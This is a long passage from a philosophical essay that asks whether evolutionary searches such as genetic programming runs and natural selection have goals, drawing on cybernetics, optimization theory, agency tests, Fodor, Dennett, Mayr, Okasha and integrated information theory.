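One example shows how the views differ. Suppose a genetic programming run, with its stopping rule switched off, has spent 25 generations evolving towards x² + x + 1, and nearly every program is now a copy of x·x + (x + 1). The experimenter then changes the target in the fitness function to x² + 2x + 1. The copies' error, measured as the area between their curve and the target's, rises from 0 to 1.00.

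The run recovers quickly. If crossover replaces the 1 in one copy with the branch x + 1 from another, the child is x·x + (x + (x + 1)), which is the new target. Each copy has seven nodes, so there are 49 ways to pick one node from each, and 3 of them produce the new curve. If crossover picks nodes uniformly, about one cross in 16 succeeds, and selection soon fills the population with the successful children.

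The experimenter changed the system itself if the fitness function is part of it. If the system is only the population and the rules for selecting and varying programs, then changing the fitness function changed only the system's surroundings.

### Steering by error

An influential version of the behavioral view comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. The paper grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device wasn't a success, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between its current state and a goal.

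Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. They called behavior purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock doesn't, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. A gun doesn't either, because it works just as well for random shooting.

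The torpedo uses negative feedback, because signals from the ship correct its course along the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior of this kind. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, because it ends before the snake can correct it. They also distinguished feedback that involves prediction from feedback that doesn't. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to.

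If the fitness function is part of the surroundings, the genetic programming run counts as teleological. The scores are signals from the target, selection uses them to reduce the error, and the population follows the target when it moves, much as the torpedo follows a ship that changes course. But like the amoeba, the population doesn't predict where its target will move. If the experimenter raised the constant term slightly in every generation, the population would keep trailing behind, however obvious the pattern was.

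If the fitness function is inside the system, the definition no longer clearly applies. It describes purpose as a relation between an object and something else, and the target would then be part of the object.

The definition is also loose. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that the 1943 paper counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behavior, so a still object "behaves" if other things move around it. He added that the paper never defines "correlation". The feedback requirement is more precise, since it is met only if the remaining error affects what the object does next.

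### Persistence, plasticity and fields

Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel identified two signs of goal-directed behavior. Persistence means returning to the path after a disturbance, and plasticity means reaching the same end from many starting points. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle leaving a dung pile. Its behavior is plastic because it moves away from the pile wherever it starts. It would also be persistent if it set off again after a gust of wind blew it back.

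The genetic programming run shows both signs, within limits. Different random populations can lead to the same curve, though many runs on harder problems never find a solution. If someone replaced half the programs with random ones, selection would soon favor the offspring of the survivors. But the end the run persists towards depends on the fitness function. If someone returned the old x·x + (x + 1) to the population after the edit, it would lose to programs that fit the new curve. If the experimenter removed the fitness function and picked parents at random, the population would drift and show neither sign.

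The biologist and philosopher Dan McShea has a theory that fits this dependence well. In *Recent Research*, he describes every goal-directed system as a small entity inside a larger "field" that guides it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the target ship. *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016) extends this account to lineages evolving by natural selection. In each case the entity is partly free to wander under local forces, and the field partly directs it.

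In genetic programming, mutation and crossover vary the population without direction, and the fitness function acts as a field that guides it through selection. Editing the fitness function sends the population in a different direction without changing the population's own rules. The population is then goal-directed because something outside it guides it. If we count the fitness function as part of the system, the field is inside the system, and the whole would be goal-directed only if something larger guided it, perhaps the experimenter.

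Babcock and McShea (2023) describe a biological case much like the changed target, from biologist Michael Levin's work. After a change to the bioelectrical field in a flatworm's body, the worm regrows with two heads every time someone cuts off its head and tail, even though its genes are the same as before. The field here is inside the worm, but it is larger than the cells it directs.

One could object that the torpedo's own machinery must matter, since a ship's sound doesn't steer a floating log. Babcock and McShea accept this. They say the mechanisms in a turtle's brain are critical when it finds its way back to the beach where it hatched. They deny only that such mechanisms are the whole explanation.

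McShea (2023) concludes, against the conventional view, that most evolutionary trends are goal-directed to some degree. A trend qualifies if it resumes after disturbances and arises from a wide range of starting points, but neither condition requires evolution to be searching for a particular organism, the idea that Felsenstein and English rejected.

### How small a target the search hits

Persistence and plasticity don't measure how hard the target was to reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed a measure that does. As Alex Flint explains in *The ground of optimization* (2020), Yudkowsky regards a process as optimization if its result ranks high in an agent's preferences but would rarely arise by itself. We can put this as a number of bits:

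optimization power = log₂(1 / share of possibilities that are at least as good as the result)

If one random program in a million scores as well as the result of a run, the search supplied about 20 bits (log₂ of 1,000,000). Each extra bit means that half as many random programs would score as well.

The number of bits depends on the possibilities we compare the result with. Among the random trees in the earlier calculation, the formula x² + x + 1 is worth 10.6 bits. The experimenter raised the figure for the same formula to 13.7 bits just by adding the four useless functions.

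The number of bits also depends on the order of preference. Suppose the best program scores 20 bits just before the target changes, and one random program in 32 does at least as well as it on the new target. Changing the target then cuts its score to 5 bits without altering the program, and the best score rises again as the run adapts. If the fitness function is part of the system, it supplies the order of preference, which changes halfway through the run. If it is outside the system, we have to supply an order ourselves, and if we use the old target, the second half of the run counts as destroying a perfect solution.

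A high number of bits doesn't imply any steering. Someone who generates a million random programs and keeps the best has about a 63% chance of getting one that scores at least 20 bits. Dembski and Marks's active information accounts for the number of tries, so it gives the weasel phrase about 124 bits, compared with 133 under Yudkowsky's measure.

Flint also reports Daniel Filan's objection that Yudkowsky's definition might count the human liver as an optimizer for money, because someone who makes a lot of money would have made much less without a working liver.

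### Systems that get back on track

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it.

His first example of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the right answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Billiard balls on a table aren't an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap isn't one either, because it keeps water in but does nothing to bring back a water molecule that is already outside.

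The computer running genetic programming resembles the square-root program in that overwriting some of the programs in its population usually delays the run without changing where it ends up. The search cannot recover from every such change, though. If someone overwrote the whole population with copies of the constant 2, and the search used crossover without mutation, no program containing x could ever appear.

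Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change gives it a different target and leaves it just as robust. His example is a robot that moves a vase to a location stored in its memory, so changing a few memory cells sends the vase somewhere else. The halfway edit is this sort of change, since it only replaces the coefficient 1 with 2. The process fits this description only if we count the fitness function as part of it, because the rest has no tendency towards either curve.

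Flint thinks it's often a mistake to ask which part of a system does the optimizing, and compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. His definition of an optimizing system also includes some things that aren't goal-directed agents, such as a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. So a run can meet his definition without having a goal the way an agent does.

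Readers who commented on the post disagreed about natural evolution. One argued that it fits the definition, with a stable balance of species as the target. If a predator hunts so well that it eats all its prey, it will die out too, and the remaining species will settle into a new balance. Since there are many such balances, this reader concluded that evolution wasn't optimizing for intelligence, which just happened to arise in one of them. Another reader preferred to define optimization by the kind of computation a system does, such as planning towards a goal, but conceded that this definition excluded evolution and probably needed broadening.

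The proposed balance is a doubtful target because new species and extinctions keep upsetting it. It also seems to have been chosen to fit the definition. Genetic programming is an easier case, since the experimenter writes down the target before the run.

### Trying many options or steering along one path

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that the word "optimization" covers two kinds of process. A selection process constructs many options, evaluates them and outputs one. Looking at one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes only one path through the world. Each decision affects the options that remain, and the missile can't go back.

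Yudkowsky's measure suits selection processes better than systems like guided missiles. For a selection process, we can compare the output with options drawn at random from a known collection. For a missile, we have to imagine the paths it might have taken and decide how likely each would have been without guidance.

A genetic programming run is mostly selection. It may try 50,000 programs, and nearly all of them can be useless as long as the last one works. But the run also involves choosing what to try next, and Demski points out that this part of a search resembles control. Every test uses computing time, and the programs in one generation limit what crossover can produce in the next.

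If the fitness function is part of the system, the halfway edit makes the run a selection process that changes its criterion, and only the program it finally returns matters. If the fitness function is outside it, the population looks more like a controller. It receives scores, produces offspring in response, and has to adapt from the programs it has already evolved. A population full of x·x + (x + 1) was well placed for the new target, but a population full of constants would have been much worse off.

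Natural evolution also fits the distinction poorly. Demski classes it as selection because it tries variants and keeps some, but he admits that it behaves more like an online process, one in which every outcome counts as it happens. An engineer can discard a thousand bad antennas before launching a good one, whereas a species has to survive in every generation and also changes the conditions its descendants will face. Demski offers this as a counterexample to his own best attempt at a definition, and says he remains somewhat confused about the subject.

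*Optimisation* draws a related distinction between behavior guided by predictions about how to achieve an outcome and behavior that has survived because it achieves the outcome. A hacker looking for a way into a secure system relies on prediction, while bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through selection. According to the post, selected behavior often fails in new conditions. The run in our example cannot predict which programs will suit the new target, and it adapts only because selection is still going on.

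### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A system might reach a target by accident. For example, a rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adjust if the pipe got wider. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

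Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 25% chance of sliding the opposite way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right, and is otherwise on the left. The first row of the table shows the mouse's chances of getting the cheese, and the other rows change one condition at a time.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
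|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants the cheese and has had a chance to learn about the change will go right in the first case and left in the other two. In the third case the cheese is still on the right, and the mouse goes left only because that is now the more likely way to end up there.

The method can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it had cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

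Whether something counts as an agent depends on what we include in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will carry on as before and make the room colder. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is combined with the process that created it. They treat a program that has finished learning by trial and error the same way, since it usually needs retraining before it can adapt.

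In the changed-target case, suppose first that the fitness function is outside the system. The edit then changes the programs' fitness scores, and the population produces different programs in response, so it passes the test.

If the fitness function is part of the system, the edit changes the system's own objective, so we have to test the system by changing the effects of its actions instead. Suppose the target stays at x² + x + 1, but the computer starts treating plus signs as minus signs and vice versa. The program x·x + (x + 1) now computes x² − x + 1, and its error jumps from 0 to 2.00. As long as mutation supplies some minus signs, the run can evolve x·x − (x − 1), which now computes the right curve. The run therefore passes whether or not we count the fitness function as part of the system. The finished program alone fails, because it would keep giving wrong answers until somebody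 restarted the search.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out two weaknesses in this approach. Someone has to decide by hand which variables describe what happens in a particular case and which describe the rules behind it, and the test gives only a yes-or-no answer.

Their alternative is a graded measure. It asks how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives each choice the right probability, and its average log-probability is

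0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always runs away from it both get the maximum of 0.69, because the measure does not distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it.

We can apply this to a tournament between two programs in which the one with the smaller error always wins. If the fitness function is inside the system, the tournament scores 0.69 for the goal of fitting the first curve, and after the edit it scores 0.69 for fitting the second. If the fitness function is outside, the tournament receives only numbers, and it scores 0.69 for the goal of picking the smaller one both before and after the edit. A crossover operator that picks cutting points uniformly at random scores zero for every goal, which is consistent with calling its variation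 blind.

### The ball in the valley

The standard objection to behavioral accounts is that they count too many things as pursuing goals. A ball released anywhere in a valley ends up at the bottom, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. It shows persistence and plasticity, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to reach the bottom.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball because they count only active behavior as purposeful, and behavior is active only if the object itself supplies the energy. But this excludes too much. They also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, so a bird gliding to its nest wouldn't be acting purposefully.

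Another response is to accept that the ball is goal-directed. Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that Nagel observed that even classical mechanics can be stated in terms of ends, for example by describing motion as minimizing some quantity. Nagel used this to argue that explanation by goals isn't special to biology. McShea's theory also seems to count the ball as goal-directed, since a large gravitational field directs a small object, though he can say that it is goal-directed only to a low degree.

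Flint accepts the ball as a weak optimizing system and compares it with a ball that has a robot to help it. A barrier across the slope stops the ball alone, but the robot lifts its ball over. A small change to the robot's memory could also make it push the ball to the top of the hill, while no comparably small change to the valley would send the ball there. *Defining optimization* calls cases like the ball alone "boring optimization" and suggests that people are usually interested in optimization that is unusual or impressive. That explains why the ball seems like a poor example, but "impressive" is too vague to set a boundary.

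MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the ball from the mouse if we treat the direction of rolling as a choice. A ball released with equal probability to the left or right of the lowest point always rolls towards that point, just as the mouse always goes towards the cheese, so the ball also scores 0.69.

The causal test does better if we apply it carefully. Tilting the whole valley changes the slope under the ball, which pushes the ball directly, so the change in its path could be mistaken for adapting. If we instead leave the nearby ground alone and dig a much deeper hole on the other side of a ridge, the ball rolls exactly as before. Its motion therefore depends on the local slope and not on where that motion will lead.

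Evolutionary search is partly like the ball in this respect. Changing the target has no effect on a tournament-based run until it changes how some existing programs rank against each other, as the earlier example with the target x + 1.2 showed. A population stuck in the maze's dead end is also much like the ball stuck on its side of the ridge.

But the ball can only move to the ground next to it, while crossover can turn x·x + (x + 1) into a quite different curve in one step. Some of these jumps land on the far side of a ridge, and selection can then build on them. The run also follows its target when a small edit to the fitness function moves it, but the ball would do so only if someone reshaped the valley. By these standards the run is much closer to pursuing a goal than the ball is, although a planner with a map could respond to the deeper hole before anything had landed in it.

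## Does having a goal require representing it?

A system's behavior can be a poor guide to its goal. Suppose an experimenter wants programs that compute eˣ and puts a table of its values in the fitness function, but limits the programs' size and supplies only arithmetic, x and a few constants. The population settles on a cubic, the closest approximation it can reach, and returns to it if someone replaces half the programs with random ones. An observer who saw only the programs might conclude that the goal was the cubic rather than eˣ, which the programs can never match exactly.

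The observer could discover the mistake by raising the size limit and watching the formula change, but only if they thought to try it. On a rival view, a system has a goal only if something in it represents the outcome, so we should look for the goal inside the system.

### Searching with an explicit objective

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". They also distinguish a system's purpose, what someone or something optimized it to do, from its goal, what the system itself optimizes for. A bottle cap has a purpose because a designer optimized it to keep water in a bottle, but it has no goal because it doesn't search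 for anything.

Hubinger and colleagues don't think behavior can show whether a system has a goal, because every behavior fits some objective. A brick, for example, perfectly maximizes the objective that gives 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else.

A genetic programming run meets the definition if the fitness function is part of the system, because the run searches through programs and the fitness function is an objective written out in code. This holds even when the programs play a game and are scored only by their payoff, since the definition requires a way to score candidates, not a description of the winning one. If the fitness function is outside the system, the system still selects programs with smaller errors, but it can't calculate those errors itself.

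Natural selection has no such function, and neither did the soup of self-copying programs. A biologist can estimate an animal's fitness by counting its offspring, but that estimate doesn't affect whether the animal survives or breeds. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as selecting organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in spreading their genes, including through relatives. But they say this is true only "to a first approximation", and they don't expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny.

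Demski objects in *Selection vs Control* that the definition leaves out some powerful systems. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without any obvious internal representation of a target. A guided missile may track its target's position and calculate its course with a formula, without trying out alternatives. By this definition the missile has no goal, even though it represents the target. Representing an outcome and searching for it are separate conditions, so a definition could require representation without search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the problem that worries them, a system that optimizes for a coherent but unsafe objective.

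### Two traits that always come together

In *Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor describes a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell. The flowers that fetch the best prices also happen to have the most elaborate roots. Even if high prices and elaborate roots always go together, she is selecting for price and not for roots, because price is what she has in mind.

Natural selection does not represent a goal. If every small black speck near a pond is a fly, frogs that snap at specks eat as well as frogs that snap at flies. Fodor asks what could make it true that selection favored snapping at flies rather than at specks.

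Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, turned this into an attack on the theory of natural selection. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out their argument in roughly these steps, where T and T* are traits that always occur together:

1. If there was selection for T but not for T*, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true. For example, T would have spread even without T*.
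2. Such claims can be true only if selection has a mind, or if there are general laws about which traits selection favors.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
5. So there is never selection for T but not for T*.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini defend step 4 by pointing out that whether a trait helps depends on countless details of the organism and its surroundings. Sober answers that the gravitational force on the earth also depends on the mass of everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. They reply that a law of gravity involves only masses and distances, while a law of evolution would have to account for every kind of creature and environment. But biologists do have narrower general results. One of Sober's examples is that, under certain conditions, if males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters.

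Sober's main reply is that "selection for a trait" just means that the trait causes organisms to reproduce more. In animal hearts, pumping blood and making a thumping noise always occur together. But an animal would be fine if a biologist muffled the noise, and would die if they stopped the pumping but kept the noise. Biologists can do something similar with two genes that always occur together, by disabling one, then the other, then both. Running these experiments takes a mind, but the causes they reveal existed before anyone ran them.

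Godfrey-Smith's *It Got Eaten* gives the example of a predator that spots a badly camouflaged animal because of its skin color and eats it. The process that colored the skin also colored an internal organ, but the organ's color had nothing to do with the animal's death. If this is true of one death, it can be true of a thousand, and the population then changes because of skin color.

In replies to critics for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say they never denied that one of two linked traits can be the cause, or that scientists can find out which. They claim that natural selection can't distinguish the two, because it can't run experiments or consult anyone's intentions and responds only to the correlation between traits and fitness, which is the same for both. Godfrey-Smith answers that selection doesn't have to distinguish them. It is enough that one trait keeps animals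 alive and the other makes no difference.

They also object that Sober's definition makes the theory empty, because the fact that a trait causes success can't explain itself. But biologists use the trait's past effects to explain a different fact, that the trait is common now, so the explanation isn't circular. The argument doesn't refute the theory of natural selection, but it still has some force on the separate question of whether selection can have a goal.

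### The largest number and the last number

Sober's method is easy to try on evolved programs. In the Royal Road runs, useless 0s hitchhiked with the first complete block of 1s. Flipping one of those 0s usually leaves the score unchanged, while flipping a 1 inside the complete block lowers it by eight points. So there was selection for the block and not for the 0s, even when every string in the population had both.

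Cases where both features affect the output are harder. Suppose programs have to return the largest number in a list, and the experimenter accidentally sorts every test list in ascending order, such as 2, 5, 9. The largest number is always the last one, so a program that returns the last number gets full marks.

To find out which feature the score depends on, we can change the list without changing the scoring program. The result depends on whether the experimenter wrote the scoring program to compute the largest number itself or to compare the output with a stored answer, which is 9 for the original list.

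| Changed list | Largest | Last | Scoring program computes the largest | Scoring program has 9 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 5 | 9 | 5 | Largest gets the mark | Largest gets the mark |
| 2, 11, 9 | 11 | 9 | Largest gets the mark | Last gets the mark |

If the scoring program computes the answer, returning the largest number earns the mark however we change the list, so Sober's method gives a clear result. If the answer is stored, the result depends on which change we make, and we can say at most that there was selection for returning 9 on that test.

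Fodor's frogs are more like the case where the scoring program computes the answer. If someone replaced the flies with lead pellets, frogs that snapped at every speck would go hungry, so snapping had helped them because it caught food.

But even where the causes are clear, they make no difference to the original run. Both kinds of program get perfect scores on the ascending lists, so they are equally likely to become parents. A person who wanted the largest number would prefer one kind once they understood how both worked, even without a test that separated them. Fodor is right that mindless selection can't do this, because it can favor one feature over another only when some candidates have one without the other.

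### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, didn't think a system has to store a description of a goal in order to have it. In *True Believers* (1981), he explained what he called the intentional stance, a method of predicting what something will do:

1. Treat it as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
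4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

If this reliably predicts the system's behavior, Dennett held, then the system really does have those beliefs and goals.

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program say that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Knowing this was useful when playing against the program, but no line of its code was about getting the queen out early. The tendency came from many other parts of the program working together.

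Dennett also thought there can be reasons that nobody represents, which he called free-floating rationales. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will get more food without competitors, but the chick doesn't know this, and natural selection doesn't represent it either. Cuckoos that behaved this way left more descendants, and a biologist can work out the reason afterwards.

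Similarly, the evolved ant program checks both sides before crossing a gap because the Santa Fe trail sometimes turns a corner there, but neither the program nor its score contains this reason.

An obvious objection, which Dennett raised himself, is that this makes it too easy to count as having a goal. His example was the lectern in a lecture hall. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and we would then correctly predict that it won't move.

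Dennett answered that the intentional stance adds nothing here, because we already knew that lecterns stay where people put them. The same applies to the brick's made-up objective. Saying that the ball in the valley wants to reach the bottom is hardly better, since we can already predict from the slope where it will go. Dennett did accept that a thermostat has something like a goal in a very weak sense, and he saw no sharp line between thermostats and people.

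This answer seems to make goals depend on how much the observer knows. A being who could calculate the path of every particle would never need the intentional stance. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone uses it. The being could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order, but it might not realize that many other finger movements would have placed the same order. This is a good reply to the charge that goals depend only on the observer, but it leaves many cases between the lectern and the stockbroker unclear.

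### Mayr's two kinds of end point

The biologist Ernst Mayr wanted to keep talk of goals in biology without applying it to everything that reaches an end point. In an interview with Web of Stories, he gives the examples of a stone falling to the floor and red-hot iron cooling to room temperature. He calls such processes teleomatic, because universal laws such as gravity or thermodynamics completely determine where they end. The ball in the valley is clearly teleomatic too. A teleonomic process, by contrast, reaches or strives towards its goal because of a program, which in living things is the genetic program.

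Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis*, centered his account on the program, by which he meant coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards an end. Requiring a program is weaker than requiring a representation of the goal. A recipe can lead to a cake without describing one, and it doesn't help the cook find another way to make the cake if a step goes wrong. Much of what genes do is probably more like a recipe than like a planner's description of the finished state.

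In a passage reproduced in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993), Mayr compares an individual's purposive behavior to that of a computer programmed to respond appropriately to its inputs, but says that natural selection is "definitely not" purposive. Genes can guide an animal's development because selection has already shaped them, but no program guides selection itself. In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program* (1983), Mayr also insists that a trait counts as an adaptation only because of what it has done, not because of what it might make possible later.

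### Treating organisms, or selection itself, as agents

Biologists often write as if organisms had aims. They may describe a cactus as an agent that wants to survive and its spines as a strategy for keeping animals from eating it. The philosopher Samir Okasha examined this habit in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha distinguishes treating the products of selection as agents, as with the cactus, from treating selection itself as an agent, as people do when they say that Mother Nature chooses the best traits.

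Okasha thinks treating organisms as agents is often justified, even though the psychological words are metaphors. An organism may respond flexibly to its surroundings, and its traits may have evolved because they helped it survive and reproduce. He also requires what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that the traits evolved for the same overall goal. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from producing pollen, which helps those genes spread. Male sterility therefore isn't a goal of the plant, though we might call it a goal of the genes.

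Wilson finds the condition too strict if any conflict breaks it. People also have conflicting purposes, and we still regard them as agents. It seems better to treat unity as a matter of degree.

Okasha largely rejects treating selection itself as an agent. If selection were an agent whose goal was fitness, we would expect fitness to rise, but he finds no general theoretical reason to think that selection maximizes it. Sober likewise notes that fitter traits can replace less fit ones without increasing overall fitness.

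For example, suppose p is the share of animals that cooperate. A cooperator has 1 + 2p offspring, and a cheat has 2 + 2p. Cheats always have one more offspring than cooperators, so they spread until none cooperate. The average number of offspring falls from 3, when all cooperate, to 2, which is the opposite of what an agent seeking high fitness would want.

Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that this way of thinking probably does more harm than good, because it has often led people to see natural selection as goal-directed. He has worked with Dennett on applying the latter's intentional stance, but now fears that such stances may sometimes mislead us about evolution. He notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended treating selection as an agent.

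In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the biologist Andy Gardner (2019) thinks Okasha pays too little attention to how biologists use the concept of an agent. Biologists routinely use fictions that are useful. For example, people who study rabbit populations may treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, with an imaginary part, because this helps with the mathematics. Gardner likewise judges the concept of an agent by whether it leads to new, testable predictions.

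Gardner also argues that biologists can't do without it when they talk about the best form of a trait, because "best" means best for some agent with some goal. What is best for one animal may not be best for its group, so the choice of agent can change the prediction, and a biologist has to say which one they mean. When the interests of a group and its members coincide completely, as in a group of genetically identical cells, he thinks either choice is valid because both give the same predictions.

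Gardner takes a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher to show that the agent is normally the individual organism and that its goal is to maximize its fitness. Veit reports Okasha's reply that Gardner is reading his own agenda into Fisher. Whether or not the theorem supports Gardner, biologists have a reason to use the agent concept as a tool if it produces good predictions. But good predictions wouldn't show that a cactus has a goal. Gardner mainly defends treating organisms, groups and genes as agents, which gives little support to treating selection as one.

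### When an experimenter has a goal

On all of these views, a person who evolves programs on a computer has a goal and represents it. The views differ on whether the search also has a goal, and on how the experimenter's goal is relevant to whether it does.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that a breeder can make it clear which traits were selected for. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got animals with floppy ears and curly tails, but we can ask them which traits they wanted. Fodor adds that the breeder only has to select with an end in view. It doesn't have to be intelligent or conscious, so a robot could do it.

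Genetic programming splits this job between the experimenter and the fitness function. The experimenter has a goal, and the fitness function scores every candidate, most of which the experimenter never looks at. The function may omit part of what the experimenter wants, as GenProg's sorting tests did, so we have to read its code to find out what a run selects for. The function is a general rule that would score even programs nobody has written, so step 4 of the argument against natural selection doesn't apply.

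Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, an evolutionary search is an optimizer if it includes the fitness function, and its objective is whatever that function computes, even if the experimenter wanted something else. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of eliminating this difference the outer alignment problem.

A computer program runs every artificial search, so applying Mayr's distinction requires asking whether the coded information leads the process towards an end. In the curve-fitting run, that information includes the target and a rule for favoring smaller errors, so the run resembles the programmed computer to which Mayr compared purposive behavior. The program that runs the soup of self-copying programs contains no end for the soup to reach, so the soup is closer to natural selection.

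Dennett's view doesn't require us to find the target in the code. If we say that the run "wants" to fit the curve, we can predict that it will follow the target when the target changes, which is much easier than tracking thousands of programs. This works badly for a population stuck in a maze's dead end, since an agent that wanted to reach the goal and knew the layout would turn around. The run therefore has a goal only to some degree. The experimenter's intentions don't affect this, so the verdict would be the same if they had typed in the wrong target by mistake.

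For Gardner, the best program is best relative to somebody's goal, which here is the experimenter's. Okasha's objection to treating selection as an agent is weaker here than in nature. When each program's score doesn't depend on the others and the search always keeps the best program, the top score can't fall as average fitness did among the cheats. Calling the search an agent is still misleading if it makes us expect foresight, because mutation and crossover are blind.

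## Do the programs that evolution produces have goals of their own?

When a run ends, the experimenter usually keeps only one program. We can't infer whether this program has a goal from whether the search had one. A search whose target is fully specified can produce the formula x² + x + 1, which doesn't represent any outcome. Natural selection doesn't represent any outcome, but it produced people, who represent outcomes when they make plans.

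### Executing an adaptation

In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited and don't try to maximize their fitness. His example is the taste bud. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and vital, so people who liked them left more descendants. In rich countries today both are plentiful and often harmful, but taste buds still respond to them the same way. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to enjoy lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers.

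Evolved programs, like taste buds, can keep doing what worked during evolution in situations where it no longer works. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved programs that learn from examples. Such a program needs a learning rate, which sets how far it adjusts itself after each error. Evolution sometimes set this rate with an unrelated calculation, such as a vector multiplied by itself, because the result happened to work well on the tasks in the run. The program uses the same calculation on other tasks, where it can give a bad rate. Similarly, the evolved ant would keep checking both sides of every gap on a trail that never turned.

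A chess program can be said to try to win, even though it only executes instructions, because those instructions compare the positions that different moves would lead to. Nothing in a taste bud compares diets by how many descendants they would produce.

### Two animats with the same score

In *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), Larissa Albantakis of the University of Wisconsin studied whether behavior can reveal a goal, using simulated creatures (animats) on a grid of 16 by 36 squares. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right. The animat moves sideways and has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. It has two sensors, two motors and up to four other elements, each either on or off. Evolution started with no connections between these elements, and an animat's fitness was the number of blocks it handled correctly.

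After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had reached perfect fitness. In six of these, the elements had feedback connections, which let them influence each other in a loop. In the other seven, signals passed only forward from the sensors to the motors. We can predict the behavior of both kinds of animat perfectly by assuming that they try to catch small blocks and avoid large ones.

Albantakis thinks the difference matters, and she measures it with Φ (phi), from integrated information theory. Roughly, one calculates how much the current state of a group of elements constrains its own past and future states, then divides the group in every possible way. Φ is the amount of this information lost in the division that loses the least.

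If two elements each copy the other's last state, any cut between them removes an effect that one has on the other, so Φ is above zero. If the first element copies a sensor and the second copies the first, the second has no effect on the first, and Φ is zero. All purely feedforward networks have a Φ of zero. In one of the feedback animats, two inner elements form a small integrated unit that excludes the sensors and motors.

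Albantakis holds that only an integrated system is a separate entity to which a goal could mean anything. She considers integration necessary but far from sufficient for having goals, and doesn't claim that either kind of animat has goals of its own. She also doubts that the animats represent much. In a similar task, larger animats with ten inner elements held only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond what their sensors supplied. That figure measures only a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the animats used the information.

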